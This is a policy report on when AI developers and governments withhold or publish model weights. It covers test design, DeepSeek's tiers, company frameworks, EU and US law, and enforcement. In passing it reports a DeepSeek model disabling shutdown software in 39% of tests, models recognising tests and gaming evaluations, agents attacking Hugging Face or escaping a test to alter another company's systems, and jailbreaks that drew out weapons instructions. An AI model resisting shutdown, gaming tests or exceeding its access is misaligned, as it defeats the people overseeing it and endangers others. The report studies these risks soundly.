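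So few people finished that the result is consistent with AI either greatly lowering or greatly raising the success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, the rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from below 2% to about 17%. The researchers had expected far more people to finish, and calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

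Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the group with AI, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

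The trial is directly relevant to Anthropic's doubts about Claude Opus 4, because participants could use that model. It found no large effect, but it was too small to rule out a dangerous one. It was also not designed to measure the worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, and the models often got DNA sequences wrong. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, and skilled users may get more from them. But the trial also gave participants a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

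Hacking scores have a similar limitation. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists six quantities that nobody has measured but that a regulator would need in order to estimate the effect of a release. One is how much harm would come from attackers who could act only if the model were easy to download, and a benchmark cannot show how many such attackers exist.

### What the rule should say about doubtful results

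Unclear results are likely to become more common as models improve. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic said that showing a model has not reached the company's next danger level "may soon be difficult or impossible" with current methods. Most decisions would then depend only on who has the burden of proof.

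A rule can instead specify how large an effect the test must rule out. If the trial by Hong and colleagues had tested a single model whose developer wanted to publish the weights, four possible rules would have led to different decisions.

| Rule | Decision |
|---|---|
| Withhold only if the test finds a statistically significant increase in success | Publish |
| Publish only if the test rules out a tripling of success | Publish |
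| Publish only if the test rules out a doubling of success | Withhold |
| Publish only if the test rules out any increase in success | Withhold |

The rule also affects the developer's incentive to test well. Under the first rule, a developer benefits from a small, noisy trial because it will rarely find a significant increase, while the third gives the developer a reason to run a larger one. By a standard calculation, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

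Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. A rule for individual releases will probably have to rely on quicker tests, with occasional trials to check what the scores mean in practice.

The rule can also treat "inconclusive" as a separate result with its own consequences. Tse and colleagues suggest staged release, access for approved researchers or a hosted service for models of intermediate risk. The developer could offer one of these while it runs a better test. The rule should set a deadline for that test and specify what happens if the result is still unclear. Otherwise, a temporary restriction could last indefinitely.

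A low score is less reliable if the model may have recognised the test. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would look safer than it is. Training a copy to score as highly as possible should reduce this problem, but nobody can be sure that doing so eliminates it. Under the rule, testers could treat a high score as evidence of danger straight away, but treat a low one as evidence of safety only if they had tried hard to raise it and checked for signs that the model recognised the test. If they found such signs, they would record the result as inconclusive.

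Two competent testers may also disagree. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus in the field. When two sound tests of the same capability give different scores, the higher score should normally count, since the lower one may only reflect a weaker attempt to elicit the capability.

Outsiders can run a worst-case test before release only if the developer gives them the weights. Anyone with enough money and skill can run one after release, but a bad result comes too late to stop publication. Tse and colleagues therefore want auditors to have full access to a model's weights and internal workings. A developer that picks its own auditor might choose a lenient one, so a regulator could assign auditors. Small developers may not be able to afford a test like OpenAI's, so the rule could let them use a simpler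 one if their model is clearly weaker than those already available. If no qualified outsider is available, the regulator could accept the developer's own test, provided the developer filed its choice of attacker, benchmarks and pass mark before seeing any scores.

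## Exceptions in AI developers' own release policies

Before December 2026, DeepSeek had not told the public what would make it withhold a model's weights. On 3 December it posted the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* on its website, which condenses an internal policy. 程 reports that in it the company repeats its commitment to open weights but now divides its models into three tiers with different conditions for publication.

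### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed models, which mark the frontier. The table is based on 程's account and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
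| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analyse how close the model comes to the red lines, apply strict safeguards, consider a staged release and get a committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Show and record a safety margin below the red lines, and get the committee's approval |

A red line is a capability or outcome that a policy treats as unacceptable whatever the benefits. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after DeepSeek applies its safeguards. Suppose the company drew a red line at 100 units of expected harm a year and estimated the remaining harm at 60, but thought it could be as high as 90. The margin would be 40 on the central estimate and only 10 on the cautious one. 程 lists measuring this margin among the problems the whole industry still has to solve.

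The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means using AI to persuade or deceive people on a large scale. According to the *Beijing News*, DeepSeek's broad definition of loss of control covers models that copy or improve themselves, deceive people, seek power or resist changes to their goals.

DeepSeek assigns a model a separate tier in each area, so a model could be at L1 in biology and L3 in hacking. Since the same weights hold both abilities, the hacking tier would determine whether DeepSeek could publish them, unless the company could remove the hacking ability first.

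In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. A model that can deceive people but rarely tries is less worrying than one that often tries. This distinction between ability and tendency is useful for a model offered to the public as a service, but less so for published weights, which people can retrain.

DeepSeek also assesses public services and weight releases separately, and it tests models without the service's filters before publishing their weights. TechNode reports that DeepSeek tests every open-weight candidate this way, while IT之家 lists the test only among the conditions for L2. Testing without filters is weaker than OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss.

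A new AI Technology Ethics Committee at DeepSeek decides whether to publish L2 and L3 models. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global reports that the committee may invite outside experts when it needs them. Because this is optional, DeepSeek's staff can make the decision alone.

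For every harm it identifies, DeepSeek records the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty, and the marginal and cumulative contributions of the release. Each model comes with a model card, a short document that summarises the test results and gives the reasons for the release, but outsiders may not see the full calculation behind the margin.

According to iFeng, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability if the remaining risk is unacceptable. DeepSeek might also offer an L3 model through its website, since the ban at that tier applies only to the weights, but the service would still have to pass a separate assessment.

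### How a rival's release changes the tier

At L1, DeepSeek publishes openly by default. From L2 upwards, it cannot publish until the committee agrees, so indecision blocks publication just as a refusal would. At L3, the committee also needs positive evidence of safety.

Because the tiers depend on other companies' models, a competitor can change a model's tier by publishing one of its own. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that scores 60 on a hacking test when the best open-weight model scores 58, which puts DeepSeek's model at L2. If Moonshot publishes a model that scores 62 before the committee meets, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. DeepSeek therefore doesn't need a special clause that relaxes its limits when a rival publishes a model.

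This is another example of the rising baseline. DeepSeek can use the record of each release's cumulative contribution to notice the total increase in risk. But a model at L1 does not have to go to the committee, so the people with the power to object may never consider it.

A model's tier can also depend on which test is used. If Claude Fable 5 marked the frontier, GLM-5.3 would be at L3 by its CyberGym score but in a lower tier by its ExploitBench score.

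DeepSeek may seldom have to apply its strictest condition. As long as open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, its best models will usually reach at most L2 in hacking, and the policy's effect will depend on how rigorously the committee reviews them.

### Green, yellow and red zones

DeepSeek's arguments for open weights closely match a passage in the framework Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.ai. Both documents list academic research, economic innovation, transparency, local control of data and customisable defences, in the same order. DeepSeek probably drew on the framework or on a common source, but sorts models differently.

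Tse and colleagues adopt their lines from a companion framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line gives early warning that a developer needs stronger safety measures. The lines create three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can release the model routinely and keep monitoring for problems.
- **Yellow:** the developer needs stronger safeguards and more controlled access, such as a staged release or a hosted service.
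- **Red:** the developer should suspend the release, and perhaps development as well.

These zones depend on how much harm a model could do, whereas DeepSeek's tiers depend on how it compares with other models, so a model can rank high in one system and low in the other. Suppose the yellow line for hacking is at a score of 50 and the best open-weight model scores 60. A new model that scores 55 is in the yellow zone but only at L1 for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek would not have to analyse its distance from the red lines. Conversely, if no existing model is any good at manipulation, a new one that slightly outperforms them all would be at L3 for DeepSeek but still in the green zone.

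DeepSeek's approach is easier to apply, because a company can compare two scores without deciding how much harm society can tolerate. The zones are better for preventing the release of a model that is dangerous but no longer unusual. A developer could compare scores to decide how closely to examine a model, and use a fixed red line to decide whether to publish it.

The framework leaves the final decision to the developer but recommends an outside audit for the strongest open-weight models. It has no clause tied to one competitor's release. Its limits can still rise if society becomes better at withstanding harm, because that ability is one of the four dimensions used to set them.

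### Policies at Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The large American companies wrote their policies mainly to decide how to protect and filter a model, rather than whether to publish it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, and eleven include measures to prevent theft of the model weights.

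| Company | What it normally does with weights | Trigger for stricter treatment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Decides model by model; published the Llama models | The model would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack | Senior company leaders |
| OpenAI | Withholds its strongest models; published gpt-oss | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or self-improvement | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
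| Anthropic | Withholds them | Capability thresholds, such as serious help with making weapons | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google | Withholds Gemini; publishes the smaller Gemma models | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as hacking and manipulation | Internal governance councils |

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) comes closest to a rule about publication. If a model reaches the "critical" risk level and Meta cannot reduce the risk, the company stops development. If a model reaches the "high" level, Meta does not release it until safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate".

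Meta defines these levels by how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack that could end in catastrophe. If criminals can already get the same help from Kimi K3, a new Meta model with equal abilities does not uniquely enable the attack, and Meta has less reason to withhold it. As at DeepSeek, a rival's release can loosen the limit without any change to the policy's wording.

OpenAI and Google avoid a shifting baseline in some areas by comparing new models with a fixed point in the past. METR quotes OpenAI's definition of a High ability in biology, which measures the help a novice gets against the tools available in 2021. Google's threshold for weapons of mass destruction uses a baseline without generative AI. A new model could cross either threshold even if published models already offered the same help.

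A fixed baseline also has a drawback. By 2030, almost every useful model might exceed the threshold when compared with the tools of 2021, so the company would learn little from the comparison about how much harm one more release would do. The company could keep the threshold as a warning and consider marginal risk separately, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### Clauses that let a developer relax its limits

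OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

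That last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 5 on some scale and a rival's rate 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 but not to 3. If the rival had the same clause, it could not cite OpenAI's 4 to justify dropping to 2. The least careful company therefore determines how far the others can lower their safeguards, but the clause does not lead them all to abandon safeguards entirely.

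The condition is very easy to meet if the competitor's model is open-weight and as poorly protected as Kimi K3, because almost any service with filters and monitoring would have stronger safeguards. It would be much harder to meet if OpenAI published weights itself, because its safeguards would then have to survive the same tampering as Kimi K3's.

Google's clause is looser. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and says that whether Google adopts them may depend on whether other companies do. The reasoning is that one company's precautions do little to protect society if its competitors take none. This is often true, but every company can use the same argument to justify waiting for the others.

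Anthropic changed its policy the most. In earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it promised not to continue training or deploying a model whose capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. METR's comparison, which covers version 2.2, lists Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. Even that version included an exception under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to regulate.

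Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic instead publishes plans for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

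The argument has some force, because a pause by a company in third place may only change who builds the dangerous model. But the new condition depends on Anthropic's own judgement of how dangerous the model is and how large a lead counts as significant. An outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic would consider Claude Fable 5.2's 18-point benchmark lead over the best Chinese model large enough for it to stop.

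A company can also pause without having promised to. Yicai's Chinese edition reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to gain time for better safeguards, and that OpenAI paused some internal training in autumn 2026. Neither delay followed from a fixed rule, so customers and rivals had no way to predict them.

### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

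Other Chinese developers have published more general measures. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* describes Alibaba's principles for its Qwen models, which include reliability, privacy and human oversight, and a Tencent framework that covers data, algorithms and operations. Neither sets a capability level above which the company would withhold a model's weights, so in practice the company's managers decide at the time whether to release them.

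Moonshot started a safety review in 2026 after researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons. Such a review can improve the next model but cannot fix the copies of Kimi that people have already downloaded, so the company would need a trigger that applies before it publishes a model.

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed safety commitments to search their models for severe dangers, be open about what the models can do and set up internal safety bodies (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). DeepSeek took two years to turn these promises into published conditions for releasing weights.

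Mint also points out that many Chinese safeguards are government requirements, so a company's own policy may not show all the limits on its releases. A Chinese developer with no published trigger could still face a government objection that the public never hears about.

### Vetted users first, weights last

A developer that is unsure about a model can release it in stages, admitting vetted users first, then opening a public service, and publishing the weights last. Vetted users can search for dangerous abilities with the filters off. A public service attracts many more people, so the developer learns what they try to do with the model and which tricks get past its filters. The developer still needs a worst-case test before publishing the weights, because people who download the model can retrain it more freely than users of the service can.

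Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, starting with its approved security partners, but this did not settle the argument about the model's safety. When Anthropic warned of a major cyberattack risk in September 2026, Z.ai could no longer withdraw the model. A staged release gives the developer several chances to stop, but these help only if it has decided beforehand what result would make it stop.

Anthropic has used the first two steps but not the third. It gave vetted companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, then released Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, to the public while limiting Mythos 5 to approved organisations. A step that looks temporary can become permanent if the policy sets no date or condition for moving to the next step.

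OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly a company can move from restricting a model to releasing it. METR quotes OpenAI's rule that a Critical ability requires safeguards during development as well as before release. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level in hacking, and Reuters reported that the company paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began giving selected organisations access two days later. Paying ChatGPT users were due to get access within days.

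Axios reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. A few days is too short to learn much from one group of users before admitting the next, so the safety of the public release depended mainly on the filters and on tests OpenAI had already run. That is defensible for a closed model, but the same timetable would be a poor one for publishing weights.

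OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages in 2019, each time publishing the weights of a larger version. The smallest had 124 million weights and the largest 1.5 billion. OpenAI could not recall the smaller versions, but it could have withheld the larger ones if people had misused them. Before publishing the largest, it reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's release schedule gave it only limited control over access to GPT-2's capabilities. In August 2019, about three months before OpenAI published the largest version, two computer science graduates released their own reproduction of it. A developer can still release a family of models in order of size, starting with the smallest, but a lack of known harm from a small model does not prove that a larger one is safe.

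### Publication on a schedule

A developer can also withhold a model's weights now and promise to publish them later. The Manhattan Institute's October 2026 proposal offers protection from antitrust law in return for scheduled releases of the weights after independent evaluation.

A schedule changes the default on a known date. The company keeps the weights private until then, and afterwards has to publish them unless the evaluation goes badly. This would put pressure on developers that now keep even their old models closed, because doing nothing would break a promise.

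The length of the delay determines how much the schedule achieves. If the frontier keeps rising by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a 4-month lag between open and closed models equals a gap of nearly 5 points. A frontier model published 12 months after its developer first sold access to it would then be 14 points below the frontier and about 9 points below the best open-weight model. Publishing it would add little danger, but few people would use it except those who need an American supplier or want to study it.

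If the company waits only three months, the model is 3.5 points below the frontier and about 1 point ahead of the best open-weight model. Users benefit more from the earlier release, but criminals might too. This makes the independent evaluation much more important and leaves the evaluator less time to do it. These figures describe general ability, so a model with an ordinary score could still be the best available for hacking.

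The evaluation's independence depends on who chooses and pays the evaluator. The schedule also needs a rule for inconclusive results. If the company may postpone publication whenever doubts remain, it can keep the antitrust protection and release nothing. If it must publish unless the evaluator proves danger, it may have to release a model that nobody knows how to test properly. One solution is to end the antitrust protection after a fixed number of postponements, which would give the company a reason to pay for better tests without forcing it to publish.

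### The company as author and judge

All twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for accountability and for updates. Companies need to make updates because tests go out of date and new dangers appear. But a developer that finds its model over the limit can also change the limit. Anthropic had promised to pause, but it weakened that promise before the promise was publicly tested. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The new rules could be stricter or looser.

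The company also interprets the policy. At DeepSeek, employees choose the tests, estimate the remaining harm, decide whether the margin is large enough and record their reasons internally. They may do this conscientiously, but their employer gains users and prestige by releasing a model and loses them by waiting. Yicai's Chinese edition doubts that companies will strictly enforce such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Companies that keep their weights closed have the opposite incentive, since a strict policy gives them a respectable reason to avoid competing with free copies of their own products.

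Outsiders can check some of this work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from established practice, including methods from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Such an assessment can expose vague thresholds or missing procedures. But a company could ignore even an excellent policy, so someone also has to examine its models and decisions.

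Two outside groups have recently assessed DeepSeek models. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess one version of V4 Pro. This may have given Concordia better information, but it also made DeepSeek its client. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested V4.1 Flash without funding or special access from DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. It ran 34 evaluations through the public API in October 2026.

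Fangcun found the model safer than earlier V4 systems in several tests. But when the model received a warning that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so the figures may not match its ordinary behaviour.

DeepSeek's new policy requires it to examine this kind of tendency as a loss-of-control risk. But Fangcun had no say in the release and used only the access any customer has. An auditor with the weights could have investigated further, and one that reported before publication could have influenced the decision to release. DeepSeek's policy allows its committee to invite such experts but does not let them block a release.

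A published policy still gives outsiders a standard by which to judge a company. Journalists could report Anthropic's change in February because the old promise was public, and anyone can now ask DeepSeek which tier its next model is in. Outsiders can put less pressure on companies that have published only general principles, since almost any release is compatible with a commitment to reliability and human oversight. A law can make following a policy mandatory. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but the developers still set the thresholds.

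## Exceptions in AI laws, export rules and free-speech law

Laws can also set conditions for releasing a model, often in layers. A law may impose a duty on every developer, exempt open models, and then cancel the exemption for the most powerful ones. Most of these layers affect how much paperwork is required, and few let officials stop a release.

| Rules | Treatment of open weights | What changes the treatment | Can officials stop publication? |
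|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Less paperwork than for closed models | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Yes, by restricting the model |
| California's SB 53 | Same duties as for closed models | Nothing | No, but they can seek a fine afterwards |
| US export control of January 2025 | Exempt | Nothing in the rule | No |
| US voluntary testing scheme | Apparently exempt | Unknown | No |
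| Chinese policy | Permitted in practice | An official objection | Yes |

### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Article 53(2) removes the first two duties if the developer publishes the weights, describes how the model works, and uses a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. This exception does not cover open-weight models whose licences forbid commercial use, according to the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025.

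A model also loses the relief if it poses "systemic risk", the act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Article 51 presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Suppose a French company publishes a model that uses 30 billion weights for each fragment of text and learned from 20 trillion fragments. By the earlier rule of thumb, training took about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so the company owes only the copyright policy and the data summary. For its next model it doubles both figures, which takes training to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations and changes its duties:

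1. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.
2. It can argue in the notification that, exceptionally, this model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics.
3. If the Commission rejects the argument, the company must write the documentation that an open model would normally escape. It must also test the model, reduce any systemic risks, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents.

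The threshold determines who has the burden of proof. A company whose model is above it has to show that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to make the case, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users. This power matters for capable models that took little computing to train, such as Kimi K2.5. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if there are new reasons.

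None of these steps prohibits the company from publishing the weights. Developers can show how they comply by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) from the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, though signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, decide whether to go ahead, and send the AI Office a report before they put the model on the market. The report notifies the office of the release but is not a request for approval.

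Article 93 also gives the Commission a stronger power, which is to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so for an open-weight model this power is most useful in the short period between the report and publication of the weights.

The Code also contains an exception that depends on other companies' releases. Signatories need not follow its security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense as a rule about theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. But the commitment does not specify which capabilities count, so a developer might claim the exception for a model that is worse than Kimi K3 at most things but better at designing viruses.

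A company that fine-tunes an open model can become the provider of the modified version and take on a provider's duties, but the Code limits its documentation to the changes it made. Without that limit, a small business could have to give regulators details of training data it has never seen.

### State laws in the United States

National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) lists California's SB 53 among the state laws in force since 1 January 2026. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law's definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model, so it covers open weights as well as public services.

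California officials cannot refuse a release under this law. If a developer breaks its own framework by publishing a model, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of a company large enough to face the law's strictest requirements. The developer can also weaken its framework before the release if it publishes and explains the change.

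New York came closer to restricting which models developers can deploy. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the act close to California's law. From January 2027, the act will require disclosure and incident reports, but it will not let the state block a release. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 appears to take the same approach and add outside audits. An audit can reveal that a company ignored its own framework, which makes the framework harder to disregard, but it does not block a release.

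Even disclosure laws may be hard to defend in court, because they force companies to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state disclosure rules may violate the First Amendment, and treat California as an early test case. The same question would apply to the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives that would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules about training data.

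### Open weights in US export rules

US export law controls listed technologies but largely exempts published material. Under section 734.7, the export regulations do not cover software that anyone can obtain and pass on. A company may therefore need a licence to send controlled software to one customer in Russia, but generally does not need one to post the same software on a public website. Harvard Law Review compares this exclusion with the exception for "informational materials" in US sanctions law, and traces both to First Amendment values of free access to information.

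In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department added model weights to its export control list for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. The bureau reasoned that a model's architecture and code are often public or easy to reconstruct, so the weights are the valuable part. Officials would judge each application by the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security. A licence exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries send weights without applying, except to countries under an arms embargo.

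The law firm King & Spalding notes that the control covered only closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Another firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says it also exempted closed models above that threshold if they were less powerful than the best open-weight model. A developer could therefore stop needing a licence for a closed model because a rival had published the weights of a more powerful one. Like the EU's security exemption, this clause let any developer in the world loosen the rule for everyone else.

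Gomes quotes the department as saying it exempted open weights because the benefits of publishing them "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" left room to change the rule later, but the department set no capability level or date that would trigger a review. Under the exemption, a company might need permission to send its weights to one trusted laboratory abroad, but it could publish them for anyone, including foreign militaries, without permission. Few companies would give away a product worth billions of dollars just to avoid applying for permission, so the loophole mattered less for evasion than for developers that wanted to publish anyway.

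Accounts of the rule's current status differ. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that President Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) writes that the bureau announced the rescission on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. According to the firm, by mid-2026 the bureau had chosen not to enforce the rule but had still not removed its text from the Code of Federal Regulations.

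Officials sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The blog had no explanation for the withdrawal. Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked GAO, the audit office of Congress, whether the May 2025 press release counted as a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations. Pillsbury, also a law firm, says the situation leaves companies to decide how much risk to take. A company exporting closed weights has to guess whether officials will start enforcing a requirement that is still in the regulations. Publishing open weights is safer, because the text exempts it even if they enforce the requirement.

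The department can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, as it did with Fable 5. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things such a letter might control: a model's weights, its answers and remote use of it. Weights fit export law most easily because they are the technology itself, but for a hosted model, controlling them would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, including people it needs to fix safety problems. Some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might also count as controlled technology. Remote use is the most doubtful case, and in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to it. The bill would strengthen control over closed services but would not affect downloaded weights.

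### The gap in federal testing

The voluntary testing scheme that President Trump set up in June 2026 "apparently" leaves out open-weight models, whether they come from Chinese developers or from American ones such as Meta and Reflection, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, August 2026). The scheme could have covered these models before publication, when officials could still influence the decision. The government has said little about the scheme, so its exact terms are uncertain.

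MacCarthy traces the exclusion partly to a lobbying campaign. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. In July, Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open weights, and most of the AI industry supported the letter. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google were initially absent but signed within days, while Anthropic did not sign. Companies on both sides had a commercial interest. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run downloaded models, and Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, competes with those models.

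MacCarthy agrees with the campaign that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but he objects that the government also excused them from testing. This exemption could have strange results. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would apparently exempt it from the scheme.

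This is backwards if the aim is to catch mistakes while someone can still correct them, because Muse Spark 1.2 is the version Meta will not be able to withdraw.

Defenders of the exclusion say testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because people can remove them, sometimes within minutes. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. That reply is rather weak, since a company can monitor fine-tuning on its own service, and distillation produces a different model. A better answer is that officials can test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

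A stronger reason for leaving out Chinese models is that a voluntary American scheme could not make Moonshot or DeepSeek wait. US officials can still test those models after release, as CAISI did with Kimi K3. Neither point justifies exempting Meta and Reflection. MacCarthy would make American safety testing a condition of access to the US market for every model, open or closed, and thinks this would give China a reason to cooperate. Foreign developers would then risk losing that access, but it is only a guess that Beijing would cooperate in response.

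### China's two commitments

Chinese leaders support open models but also insist on control. In a speech on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster points out that Xi also called for security and controllability in that speech, and ended it by urging better measures against loss of control. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI likewise commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security".

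Webster doubts that Xi's line about openness was a promise to developers, as some observers thought, partly because the phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 government plan, before modern language models existed. He concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two aims. Chinese law has a broad standard and no published rule about weights. In practice, developers may publish weights, but officials can stop them through legal or informal means.

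Chinese officials allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so Webster infers that they did not consider those releases an unacceptable risk. He does not expect political dissent to change their minds. The government already makes people verify their identity online and monitors the main platforms, so a dissident with a powerful model would still struggle to reach a large audience unnoticed. He thinks a serious threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests is more likely to change their minds.

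A Chinese developer therefore faces a different kind of uncertainty from an American one. Chinese officials have tolerated many releases, but they have not set a capability score below which they promise not to object. DeepSeek's three-tier policy may help with this, since a company that has documented its own limits is better prepared if officials question it.

### What governments can enforce after publication

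Once a developer has published a model, a government has to act against the people who distribute, host or use it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only when applied at the right chokepoints, the few places through which many users must pass.

A US ban on a model could be enforced through hosting sites, cloud companies and businesses that use the model. It could make Hugging Face delete the model and its known copies, and most people would not look much further. MacCarthy notes that the law can reach Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud servers many users need because they lack suitable hardware. Webster says the most capable open models can require millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity. A government could also forbid businesses to use a banned model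 in their products. Banks, hospitals and listed companies would probably obey, because they have lawyers and a lot to lose.

Enforcement gets much harder beyond these places:

- **Altered copies.** A site can recognise an exact copy of a file automatically. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new file no longer matches, and someone has to work out where it came from.
- **Rented servers.** A cloud company that sells access to a named model knows what it is selling. One that rents out bare machines may not know which model a customer has loaded, and finding out could mean inspecting private data.
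- **Private copies.** A person who downloaded the model before the ban can keep it offline. Police would need a reason to search that person's computer.
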